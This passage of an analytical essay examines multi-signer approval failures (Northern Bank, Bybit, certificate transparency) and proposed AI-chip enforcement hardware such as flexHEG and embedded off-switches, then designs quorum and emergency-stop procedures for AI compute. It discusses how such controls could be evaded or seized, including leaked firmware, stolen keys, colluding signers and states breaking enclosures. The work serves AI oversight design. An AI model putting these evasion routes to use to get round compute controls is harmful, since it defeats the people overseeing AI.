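An approval rule at the Northern Bank in Belfast had failed in a similar way 17 years earlier. The bank's vault opened only if two managers worked together. In December 2004 thieves dressed as policemen got into the managers' homes, held their families hostage and made the two men help steal about £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the employees with taking part willingly, but he was acquitted. Bunn and Sagan count the robbery as a coerced insider conspiracy. It more closely resembles the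 Ronin case, because the two managers had not plotted together. One gang controlled both of them on the same night, which vetting could not have prevented.

### Bybit: approvers who saw the wrong thing

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth roughly $1.5 billion, from the digital-currency exchange Bybit. It was the largest theft of its kind, and the FBI again blamed North Korea. Three people, including the chief executive, approved a change that gave the thieves control of the money, believing it was a routine transfer between two of Bybit's own accounts.

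Bybit used approval software from another company, Safe. Investigators found that the thieves had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered what Bybit's three approvers saw. The approvers also had separate signing devices, but these did not describe the transaction in a form that most people could understand. The theft did not require any of the approvers to be dishonest or unusually careless.

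Similar thefts had occurred before Bybit's. Radiant Capital, a lending service, lost about $50 million in October 2024 after three of its 11 keyholders approved transactions that looked normal on their screens. The Indian exchange WazirX lost about $235 million in July 2024 under a rule that required four approvals, three from its own staff and one from an outside custody firm. WazirX said the custody firm's interface had shown WazirX staff something different from what they signed, while the custody firm denied that anyone had breached its systems.

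These thefts are a serious warning for any quorum, because three people who look at the same false screen protect no better than one. Bybit discovered its loss the same day, much faster than Sky Mavis had, but by then it could not stop the transfer.

### Four types of failure

The failures fall into four types, which differ in whether adding approvers would help:

| Type | What goes wrong | Examples | Would more approvers help? |
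|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | Approvers agree among themselves to break the rule | Gandhi's bodyguards, the 1998 Russian plot | Yes, unless the newcomers share the motive |
| Shared dependence | One event or organisation controls several approvals | Ronin, Northern Bank | Only if the newcomers are truly separate |
| Deceived approvers | Honest people approve something other than what they intend | Bybit, Radiant | Not if they rely on the same information |
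| Routine approval | People could see the problem but don't look | Minot | Perhaps a little, but each may check less |

A single case can belong to more than one type. Bybit's approvers were all deceived together because they depended on the same software, and habit may have made them less suspicious. Distinguishing the types is still useful because the remedies differ. Training people to read requests more carefully could prevent another failure like Minot, but it won't help approvers whose screens show a false request. They need a second source of information that the attacker does not control.

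Of the four types of failure, only collusion requires two dishonest people. Multiplying the approvers' individual chances of corruption therefore leaves out the other three, including the ones that caused the largest losses in these cases.

### Why certificate transparency exists

A log can reveal an improper approval afterwards, but only if an insider can't alter it unnoticed. Physical seals don't reliably ensure this. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of 120 commonly used types of seal. The testers defeated every type in ways that normal inspections would miss, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from a hardware shop. The root key ceremonies also use tamper-evident bags, and the weakness of seals is one reason to have safes, cameras and witnesses as well.

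Mathematical methods can protect digital records better. The best-documented example is certificate transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate issued by a company known as a certificate authority. Browsers trust many such authorities, and any of them can technically issue a certificate for almost any site. No quorum is required, so a single bad authority can endanger the users of almost any site.

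In 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, probably hundreds of thousands. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July but did not warn the public. The public learned of the false Google certificate in late August, when an Iranian user reported a browser warning. Google had no list of the certificates that other companies had issued in its name, so it could not have checked for false ones itself.

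Google's engineers proposed a public list of certificates and published the technical standard in 2013. Since 2018, Chrome has required nearly all new certificates to be in public logs. A certificate authority submits each certificate to logs run by different operators, and each operator returns a signed receipt. Chrome rejects a certificate without enough receipts. Website owners, or services working for them, can then search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

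### How an append-only log works

The logs rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator calculates a fingerprint for each. It then combines the fingerprints of A and B and fingerprints the result, and does the same for C and D. It combines the two new fingerprints into a single fingerprint called the root, which it signs and publishes.

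To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only the fingerprint of D and the combined fingerprint of A and B. Anyone can fingerprint C, combine it with D's fingerprint, combine the result with the A and B fingerprint, and check whether the final result matches the published root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion certificates needs about 30.

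A similar proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. When certificates E and F arrive, the new root combines the old root with a fingerprint for the new pair. Someone who saved the old root needs only that one extra fingerprint to check that A to D are unchanged. If the operator had altered or deleted any of them, the result would not match the new root.

These checks are sensitive enough to catch accidents. In 2021 a single wrong bit, probably from a hardware fault, made one of the logs run by the company DigiCert fail them, and DigiCert had to retire the log.

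A dishonest operator could still keep two internally consistent versions of a log and show one to the victim and the other to everyone else. People can discover this only by comparing the roots they have received. Chrome requires receipts from different operators, which makes this harder because at least two operators would have to cooperate or be compromised.

### What the logs have caught

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees of the security company Symantec, then a major authority, had issued it during internal testing. Symantec dismissed the employees and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's staff found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec then looked again and reported another 164, covering 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. After further problems, browsers stopped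 trusting Symantec's certificates.

The log therefore showed that Symantec staff had broken the rules and that the company's first account was incomplete. Symantec could not delete entries to match that account, as it could have with a private log.

A more recent case shows that public logs do not guarantee prompt detection. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for a popular public service. Public logs accurately recorded the certificates, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, about a year and a half after the first was issued. Cloudflare admitted that its own monitoring should have caught them. It found no evidence that anyone had misused them, and only some software trusted Fina.

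Certificate transparency detects false certificates but does not prevent them. An authority can log a false certificate, collect the receipts and use the certificate immediately. A receipt is only a promise to add the certificate to the log, typically within 24 hours, so an attack could be over before the certificate is visible. The main protection is that an authority caught cheating can lose its business. As with the root key's custodians, this deters organisations with a future to protect much more than it deters someone who needs to cheat only once.

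### Successes leave no record

Nobody is known to have misused the root key in about 60 ceremonies. Even if every ceremony had been a separate test, this record would rule out only misuse rates above roughly 5% per ceremony, because at a 5% rate there would still be about a 5% chance of no misuse in 60 ceremonies. Most of the ceremonies were probably not tests at all, because there is no sign that anybody tried to corrupt them.

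The digital thefts have the opposite bias, toward failures. Ronin and Bybit are famous because the thieves succeeded, while an approver who refuses to sign a suspicious transaction seldom makes the news. Thieves also look for the weakest arrangements, so the victims may be worse protected than the average owner. Here too the denominator is missing, so we can't calculate a failure rate for a rule of three or five approvals from these cases.

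Certificate transparency is partly an exception, because the logs contain legitimate certificates as well as false ones. Researchers can therefore calculate an error rate, at least for the errors that somebody recognises. They could do the same for an approval system if it recorded every request, including refused ones.

Staged attempts could supply some of the missing evidence, provided the people being tested don't know the plan in advance. Wackenhut, the security contractor at Y-12, received "outstanding" ratings in mock attacks and $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2004, government inspectors found that its managers had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target and how many attackers there would be. According to Bunn and Sagan, several participants also said that defenders had disabled the sensors that would have recorded them as shot.

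## How proposed AI enforcement hardware would let people change its rules

Designers of AI enforcement hardware propose using digital signatures, quorums and tamper-resistant devices, the same tools that the keepers of the internet's root key use. The hardware designs exist only as written proposals. The designers explain how people could stop the hardware or change its rules, but they leave open some of the most important choices, including who those people would be.

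### Hardware that runs only proven programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed hardware that would run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that the program obeyed a set of rules. A DNA synthesis machine would make only products that came with a proof of safety, and an AI chip would run only programs that came with a proof that they met the chip's specification. People would write the rules, while AI could write the program and the proof. The hardware would only have to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one. One complete proof checker is about 300 lines long.

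To let people change the rules, Tegmark and Omohundro propose a "meta-contract", a rule that governs changes to other rules and might set out a voting procedure. They do not specify who would vote, how many votes a change would need, or who could alter the procedure.

They did consider insiders, warning that advanced AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and that a small group with too much power becomes a target. *Regulating AGI*, a later essay by Omohundro, argues against having people approve an AI's individual actions, because people are too slow and too easy to coerce. It proposes that they define the rules in advance instead. But the people who vote on the rules can also be bribed. A proof can establish that an update followed the voting procedure, but not that the voters were honest, free from threats or aware of what they were approving.

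Omohundro reports that a larger group published a broader framework for such guarantees in 2024. AI has also become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes a specification and an AI supplies the program and its proof. The harder problems now are writing the right specification and trusting the hardware. In the 2023 review *provably safe ai*, Bayesian Investor notes that a proof about hardware is only as reliable as one's understanding of the hardware, but calls this a relatively minor issue. That seems too optimistic, because a proof about a chip's design doesn't cover a chip that someone has physically altered. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves list provable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

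### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

In 2025, Petrie and colleagues proposed flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a design that uses a sealed enclosure and a second processor. It would not need a proof for every program. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the engineering. In the strongest version, the second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits on the only path by which data can reach the AI chip.

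A huge training run can't be detected from a single chip's share of the work, which looks like ordinary arithmetic. Each guarantee processor would therefore attach to its outgoing data a list of how much computing every contributing chip had done. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000. A single running total would count A's work twice and reach 5,000. If the total passed an agreed limit, the guarantee processor could halt the run.

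The enclosure is meant to stop people from bypassing the guarantee processor. Sensors would detect a breach, and the device could then wipe its secret keys or destroy the AI chip with a voltage surge.

One version of the enclosure would be vulnerable to an insider at the manufacturer. It would derive a secret key from the electrical properties of its wall, so cutting the wall would destroy the key. Without the key, the chip could not decrypt its firmware, the basic software it needs to run. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it to unlock all their chips, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single rogue employee could leak it. A version that destroys the chip would not depend on keeping the firmware secret.

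### How an update gets approved

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only as a signed update. Petrie and Aarne publish the check as a short program. The device holds a list of authorised signers, a public key for checking each one's signatures, and a number, k. When an update arrives, the device does the following:

1. It calculates a fingerprint of the update file.
2. It goes through the attached signatures, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted.
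3. It checks each remaining signature against the fingerprint and the signer's public key, and counts the valid ones.
4. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

Suppose there are five signers, A to E, and k is three. An update with two signatures from A, one from B and one from a stranger fails, because only two of the five signers have signed it. If C adds a valid signature, the update passes.

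This would stop a lone insider, but it only counts keys, so it can't detect that one company controls three of them, as Sky Mavis in effect controlled five of Ronin's nine, or that the signers saw a false screen, as Bybit's did. It also has no way to record an objection, so D and E can't vote against the update and might not know it exists.

An update can also change the check itself, including the list of signers and the number required, so any three signers can end the three-of-five rule. Suppose A, B and C sign an update that removes D and E and lowers k to two. A and B can then remove C and lower k to one, so that either of them can act alone. Both updates satisfy the rule in force when they are signed.

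Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a change to the whole system than for adjusting a number within a set range. They don't say how many signatures either should need, or which requirement would apply to changing the signers. Even an adjustment within the set range could matter a great deal if the number is the maximum size of a training run.

Owners might also ignore an update they disliked. To prevent this, the device could require a periodic licence that sets the oldest version of the rules still allowed. If each licence lasted three months, an owner could put off a stricter rule for up to three months.

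### States with a veto

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rival states might share control. In their basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules, so each has a veto. Each version of the rules expires after a period such as three months, and the chips then lock. If the states can't agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.

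Without the extension, one state could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. This would be especially dangerous if that state had secretly found a way to unlock its own. But if one signature is enough for an extension, a state that has just agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. Requiring two signatures out of three makes that harder, but lets any two states coerce the third by refusing to sign either new rules or an extension.

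Aarne and Petrie also discuss a permanent minimum, which they compare to a bill of rights. Chips would always allow small computing jobs, even after the current rules had expired. This would limit what the signers could take away. But if someone found a dangerous flaw in the minimum, the signers could not force owners to install a fix.

David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG went further and would have barred certain future rules altogether, such as one that made chips report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably infeasible in early versions. Someone would have to define "reporting" or "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to recognise it, and the firmware enforcing the ban would have to be correct from the start, because nobody could update it. They add that the people with power over the rules might not choose to limit their own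 power.

### Switches that need constant renewal

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of tiny circuits into each AI chip. Each circuit would perform a small but essential task, such as routing data, only while it had permission.

When the chip starts up, each circuit has an allowance of zero. The circuit generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that number with a private key. If the signature is valid, the circuit increases its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops and the chip no longer works properly. Each request uses a new random number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.

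The chip therefore turns off unless someone keeps it on. Petrie chose this design because a thief could shield a stolen chip from any signal telling it to stop. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip.

But the authoriser could shut down a company's data centres just by declining to sign a licence, or extort money by threatening to. Petrie treats who decides as outside the paper's scope, but mentions national regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options. To protect the private keys from theft, Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties. That makes it harder to grant a licence improperly but easier to withhold one, because if all five members of a quorum must sign, any one of them can turn off the chips.

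An accident could have the same effect. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. But the allowances return to zero whenever the chip restarts, so a power cut would remove that extra time. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, the chips would stop for good. Keeping backups in several places reduces this risk but gives thieves more places to steal the key from.

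The switch would not work instantly either, because a chip keeps running until it has used up its allowance. A licence long enough to keep a chip running through a communications failure could also let a dangerous program run for days after the authoriser had decided to stop it.

### Four kinds of override

Overriding this hardware could mean stopping the chips, permitting an exception, loosening a rule or replacing the rule-makers. An exception might allow one training run to exceed the limit, while a looser rule would raise the limit for everyone. The designs give these powers to different people:

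| Override | Proof-checking hardware | FlexHEG | Embedded off-switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the chips | Unspecified | Whoever issues licences, or enough signers to let the rules expire | The authoriser, by not renewing licences |
| Permitting an exception | Nobody, unless the rules provide for it | One or more governments, by licensing a particular job | Nobody yet; Petrie leaves licences for particular jobs to future work |
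| Loosening a rule | Whoever the meta-contract names | Any k signers, or all the approving states | The authoriser, by changing its own policy |
| Replacing the rule-makers | Unspecified | The current signers, through an update | Nobody on existing chips, because the public keys are part of the circuit |

FlexHEG has the most detailed answers, but they mostly deal with states rather than the people acting for them. Aarne and Petrie do not settle which officials would hold a state's private key or how many of them would have to agree to use it. If three states each let one official sign alone, a rule requiring all three states' signatures would depend on three people.

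Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several governments might be enough for an exception. No single government could then shut down a user, but a developer could take a dangerous project to whichever government was most lenient or easiest to bribe. If every government had to sign, any one of them could block a legitimate project. Petrie and colleagues also suggest permanent approval, which nobody could later withdraw, for specific programs known to be safe. They admit that the danger of an AI model may become clear only long after its release.

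For off-switches, the power to replace the rule-makers is the hardest to provide. Fixing the public keys at manufacture prevents an insider from quietly adding a new authoriser later, but it also means that nobody could remove a corrupt authoriser without replacing the chips. Transferring the private key to someone else would help only if the old authoriser had kept no copy.

### Backdoors

A mechanism that lets authorized people control a chip might also let attackers control it. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposed built-in kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile states would exploit them. Petrie's main design partly addresses this risk, because the chip stores only public keys and so contains no secret to extract. But anyone who stole a private key could license every chip that relied on it. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches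 of chips to limit the damage.

States may also suspect one another of hiding weaknesses in the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. The remedies they suggest include open designs, joint development in which rival states justify every choice to one another, and detailed inspection of a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors examined one device in 1,000 and never missed a fault, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices. With 100 tampered devices the chance would fall to about 10%, and a single one might be enough to steal a powerful AI model.

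Another remedy is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one made by each of two rival blocs, and lock the device if their outputs differ. Neither bloc could then secretly permit a forbidden computation. But either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output, which would trigger the lock.

### Abuse by the people in charge

People who legitimately hold the keys could also misuse them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that governments could use carelessly designed hardware for surveillance and for suppressing legitimate activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

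Aarne and Petrie propose limiting the enforcement features to specialised AI chips, keeping them out of personal devices and requiring several states to agree on the rules. They also argue that governments convinced of AI's dangers would impose controls even without this hardware. That may be a reason to prefer the hardware to cruder controls, but it does not restrain whoever holds the keys.

A more convincing reply is to give the hardware less power. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the best way to preserve the privacy aims of Dalrymple's idea is probably to use the chips only to verify how their owners have used them, without forced updates. Nobody could then use the guarantee processor to turn off someone else's chips, but it also could not stop a forbidden training run, so governments would have to respond by other means.

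### Locks that a state could break

An attacker who can get round the hardware that checks signatures can also get round these rules. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably break the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that people will probably be able to circumvent chip-based checks until research makes substantial progress.

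A secret way to unlock the chips could also upset the balance between states. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model, two rivals each value keeping an agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains by breaking the agreement only if its chance of winning, given no catastrophe, is above 74% (1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74). A state that could unlock its own chips while its rival's stayed locked might well have a better chance than that. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that the chips enforce.

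Petrie proposes compensating for weak locks by putting thousands of these circuits on the chip. Because a flaw common to every circuit would defeat that defence, Petrie also suggests mixing several designs, including one that uses no cryptography. This makes the chip much harder to attack, but it doesn't protect the authoriser, which issues the licences. If one organisation issues them for every design, a corrupt insider there may be able to unlock all the circuits at once.

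### From paper to hardware

Some parts of this hardware exist. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported a prototype that monitored a chip's power use, and an early version of Nvidia's "confidential computing", which can provide evidence of what software a chip is running. Nvidia did not claim that the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Three months later, Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the technologies needed to verify an agreement on AI did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested.

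Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that adding it to existing chips would take two to four years if integration proved straightforward, so a project that began when they wrote would finish between 2027 and 2029. Building it into new chips would take longer, with one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use in frontier work. If a manufacturer started in April 2025, both steps would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Neither timetable would produce a finished system by late 2026.

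The work would also need help from chip designers, so Nvidia's opposition to kill switches is a serious obstacle. Petrie and colleagues hoped that US export controls would create demand for secure hardware. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required some foreign data centres to protect AI models from theft, even by rogue employees with physical access, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

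## Designing an override that no small group can defeat

The update check that Petrie and Aarne propose accepts a change once k of n listed signers have signed it, but they don't specify k or n. If k is too low, a few corrupt signers can change the rules by themselves. If it is too high, a few absent or hostile signers can block a change that everyone else needs.

### Seizing and blocking

Suppose each of n approvers has the same chance, p, of falling under an attacker's control through bribery, coercion or deception, and that losing one makes it no more likely to lose another. The chance that the attacker controls k or more of them is:

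P = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), adding the terms from j = k to j = n

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. With five approvers, a threshold of three and a 5% chance each, there are ten ways to pick three people, each with a probability of 0.05³ × 0.95², for a total of 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances for four and five people brings the risk to about 0.12%.

Real approvers share employers, software and governments. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event gives the attacker control of all five, the risk rises to 1% + (99% × 0.12%), or about 1.1%. The common cause accounts for about nine-tenths of that risk.

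Adding approvers barely helps. With nine approvers and a threshold of six, the risk from separate failures falls about a thousandfold, to one in 870,000, but the same 1% common cause keeps the total risk at 1.0%. Separating the approvers helps much more. Suppose the nine work in three groups of three, and each group has its own 1% chance of an event that captures all its members. The attacker now needs two such events, or one event and three individual failures in the other groups, so the total risk is about 0.04%. The percentages are invented, so only the comparison matters, and it holds whenever a single shared failure is more likely than several separate ones.

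The opposite failure is that too few people are available to approve a change. The table assumes that each approver is unavailable 10% of the time, again independently:

| Rule | Attacker controls enough (5% each) | Too few available (10% away) | People needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% | 1 |
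| 6 of 9 | 0.0001% | 0.8% | 4 |

The last column is n − k + 1, the smallest number of refusals that leaves fewer than k people to approve. Aarne and Petrie put the blocking number at n − k, which is one too few. Under a three-of-five rule, if two people refuse, the other three can still approve. Raising the threshold makes seizure harder but lets a smaller group block approval, and under a unanimous rule any one person can block it.

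Aarne and Petrie point out that when every state has a veto, the state most willing to take risks decides whether a new restriction is adopted, and the most cautious state decides whether an existing one is loosened.

When an override needs k of n approvers, a group that acts together can neither seize it nor block it if the group has fewer than k members and no more than n − k. If three blocs each have three of nine approvers, a threshold of six or lower lets any two blocs overrule the third, and a threshold of seven or higher lets any one bloc block everything, so no threshold prevents both. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because without one the others could, for example, slow down a type of chip that only one state uses heavily.

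### Why people who check one another collude

The formula treats the approvers' failures as independent, but conspirators agree to act together, so it matters what makes such agreements easy. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) considers a worker who makes parts and an engineer who inspects a sample and tells the owner how many are faulty. If the owner can see every payment, he can get honest reports cheaply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, so that the engineer gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker according to the report.

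This arrangement fails if the worker secretly rewards the engineer for overlooking faults, usually with favours rather than money, so that the two share what the worker gains. In Tirole's simplest case, where the owner has no other information about quality, the engineer's reports become worthless. The reports regain some value if the owner later sees a result that depends on quality and can base the engineer's pay on it. Basing pay on results is harder for someone who approves AI rules, because the harm from a bad decision might appear years later or be too great for any penalty to matter.

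Tirole argues that long relationships help such coalitions last, and sees this as one reason organisations hire outside consultants and rotate civil servants. The supporting evidence is mostly observational, such as a French sociologist's finding that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers.

In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2017) suggest that an employer could make these deals harder to strike by keeping the inspector's incentives secret from the person under inspection. Suppose a factory owner gains $50,000 by dumping waste but loses $100,000 if an inspector reports it. The regulator detects half of all false reports, and an inspector caught lying loses a bonus. If everyone knows the size of the bonus, it has to be $100,000 to deter dumping. An inspector who lies then expects to lose $50,000, and a bribe that covers this loss would use up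 the owner's whole gain.

Suppose instead that half the inspectors, chosen secretly, have the $100,000 bonus and the rest have none. An owner who offers a small bribe has an even chance of meeting an inspector who refuses it, so the expected penalty is $50,000, which cancels the gain. A $50,000 bribe would be sure to succeed, but it would also cancel the gain. This arrangement halves the average bonus, and the cheapest mix of bonuses in the model lowers it to about $31,000.

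This can backfire, because inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, and the briber can't see that either. If many of them would only narrowly refuse a bribe, cutting some bonuses may make more inspectors willing to accept one than raising others makes unwilling. Ortner and Chassang suggest secretly varying how closely the employer watches each inspector, which honest staff are less likely to resent than unequal pay. They compare this to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them.

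*Turning Bribes into Lemons* (Stapenhurst and Clausen, 2026) proposes preventing bribery by keeping both parties uncertain, as in poker. In its example, a developer will make £10 million from a hotel if an auditor destroys evidence that the hotel would harm wildlife. The regulator could prevent this by promising the auditor £10.1 million for the evidence, but the paper's scheme does it for half as much.

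The regulator secretly gives the developer and the auditor each a random number between 0 and 1. If the evidence comes out, the regulator pays £10.1 million to the person whose number is at least twice the other's. Half the time, nobody qualifies. Suppose the two consider hiding the evidence and splitting the £10 million equally. A person whose number is 1 has a 50% chance of winning the prize, which is worth £5.05 million on average, so they turn down the £5 million. Anyone still willing to deal must therefore have a lower number. A person with the highest remaining number then faces the same choice and also refuses, and this repeats for lower and lower numbers until nobody accepts.

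An enforcer who learned both numbers could still make the deal work, so the full version also randomises the winning margin. Stapenhurst and Clausen prove that this prevents every possible side deal at essentially the lowest possible cost. That cost falls as a conspiracy needs more members, from half of the corrupt gain with two people to a seventh with seven.

The proof assumes that people reason perfectly, that they can't prove their numbers to each other, and that the regulator pays the prizes it promises. Those prizes would also be very large. For an outsider to bribe six approvers, seven people must agree, including the outsider. If an illicit training run were worth $10 billion, the regulator would owe an average of $1.4 billion whenever someone exposed a plot. No prize would tempt people who act from conviction. The more practical lesson for approvers is that conspirators should never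 know how closely their partners are being watched, or whether a partner is an undercover investigator.

### A worked case: raising the limit on training runs

Suppose AI chips refuse any training run above 10^26 operations, and a developer wants the limit raised to 10^27. Nine institutions in nine countries each appoint three approvers, which makes 27 in all. Three of the countries belong to one bloc, three belong to a rival bloc, and three belong to neither. The procedure takes about two months:

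1. The developer publishes the proposed update in a public log.
2. For 30 days anyone can examine it, and all 27 approvers read it and publish their questions.
3. A random draw picks one approver from each institution.
4. Within three days, the nine vote separately and give written reasons. Six must approve.
5. An approved update waits another 30 days, during which approvers can withdraw. It lapses if fewer than six approvals remain.
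6. The log's operators confirm that the approvals still stand, and the chips accept the update.

The threshold of six is a compromise. Five would be easier to reach, but it would allow a combined attack described below, and loosening a limit wrongly is probably worse than loosening it late.

The old limit stays in force until the new one replaces it, so approvers who refuse to sign can't turn off anyone's chips. This is possible only because the new limit is looser. Aarne and Petrie observe that rules that can only become more permissive need no forced updates, because owners install the updates by choice. A stricter limit would need expiring licences or something similar, which someone could withhold.

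The random draw makes bribery in advance more expensive. If the same nine people decided every request, an attacker who had bribed six of them would always win. With the draw, an attacker who has bribed one approver at each of six institutions succeeds only if all six are picked, which has a one in 729 chance, or (1/3)^6. Bribing 12 people raises the chance to about 14% at most, and guaranteeing success takes 18. But an attacker who had bribed only six people and could submit a request every week would have a 30% chance of success within five years. The rules should therefore limit requests to perhaps four a year, which cuts the chance to about 3%. The random number must also come from a public source that nobody can predict when the request is submitted. Otherwise the attacker could keep rewording the request until the draw picked the bribed approvers.

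The draw does not screen out approvers who are corrupt for reasons of their own. If each of the 27 approvers has a 5% chance of being corrupt, each of the nine drawn has the same 5% chance.

Each approver reads the update on a device that fetches the file from the log, calculates its fingerprint and displays the old limit beside the new one. A separate device signs only that fingerprint. Three teams that share no software each build a version of the reading device. The three institutions in each bloc use different versions, so a hacked version deceives at most one approver per bloc. Updates of this kind should change only a number in a settings file, because few approvers could spot a harmful change in thousands of lines of code.

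Seven organisations run copies of the log, and a chip needs confirmation from three of them. The blocking formula applies to these operators too, so it takes five of them to block a change. If the chip needed confirmation from all seven, any one operator could block every change without being an approver.

A log can't reveal a signature that somebody made in secret and never published. Petrie and Aarne note that proving someone did not sign an update would require evidence from every device that holds the key. As a partial remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the signing device number everything it signs. If the log contains an approver's signatures 41 and 43 but not 42, the missing signature needs to be explained. They leave the details to further research.

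Approvers who sign under threat need a way to report it without the person threatening them finding out. They could enter a second code, which produces a normal-looking signature but secretly sends the update to a new panel at the end of the waiting period. The system should also send one in five approved updates to a new panel at random, so that a new panel doesn't prove that somebody signalled. Chassang and Padró i Miquel recommend acting at random in investigations too. An attacker who has threatened six people would also have to guess which of them signalled. A dishonest approver could misuse the code to cause delay, so each update should get only one new panel. This limit would leave the new panel's members without the same protection.

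Approvers serve for three years and can't be reappointed, and one of the three at each institution is replaced every year. A new government that wants to install loyalists at its institution can therefore appoint only one in its first year, which gives it a one-in-three chance of having a loyalist on a given panel. A central fund pays every approver the same, whatever they decide. Outside reviewers recheck a random sample of decisions, and they check some approvers more often than others.

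If any six approvers could rewrite the procedure, they could avoid following it. Changing the institutions, the thresholds, the draw or the waiting periods should therefore require 19 of the 27 approvers and a six-month wait. Two blocs together have only 18 approvers, so they can't remove the third. This also means that the nine approvers in any one bloc can block a change, but a veto is easier to accept here than for ordinary updates because the existing procedure keeps working.

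### Stopping in an emergency

Raising a limit can wait two months, but a dangerous program may have to be stopped within an hour. A wrongful stop is also a less serious mistake, since it usually leaves chips idle rather than doing lasting harm. So it makes sense to let fewer people order a stop, but only for a short time.

If any two of five duty officers from different institutions can stop the chips at a data centre, the chance that too few officers are available is 0.05% on the assumptions in the first table. The chance that an attacker controls two of them is 2.3%, which is far too high if the officers can loosen a rule but perhaps tolerable if they can only stop the chips briefly.

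Petrie proposes off-switches that stop a chip unless someone keeps renewing its licence. Officers can then stop the chips by blocking a renewal, so the blocking formula gives the number of officers needed to stop them. To let two of five officers stop the chips, each renewal must require signatures from four of the five. If officers signed by hand and each was away 10% of the time, the chips would stop by accident 8% of the time. Computers should therefore sign the renewals automatically until an officer intervenes. If each computer is down 0.1% of the time and they fail independently, two or more will be down together only about 0.001% of the time.

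Two officers could still keep a data centre off permanently by blocking every licence renewal. To prevent this, the chips should also accept a licence approved by six members of a nine-person panel drawn that day, which would limit any stoppage two corrupt officers could cause to about three days. Manufacturers would have to build both ways of licensing into the chips from the start, because Petrie's design fixes the authorisers' public keys in the circuit.

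Licences that last for days would let chips run far too long in an emergency. Shorter licences need reliable delivery, and Petrie suggests satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups. Petrie and Aarne mention one-way data links, which could deliver frequent licences to an isolated data centre without letting any data out. Even an hourly licence would expire too late to stop a program that does its damage in minutes. If the owner cooperates, staff should cut the power. The off-switch is for cases where the owner refuses or the chips have been stolen.

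Some chips may be running hospitals or power grids when an emergency stop is ordered. Aarne and Petrie consider applying a veto only to chips used for AI research and letting chips that run finished systems continue under basic rules. Exempting the latter from emergency stops too would limit the harm from a false alarm, but it wouldn't help if the dangerous program was a finished system.

### How strong is the evidence for each part?

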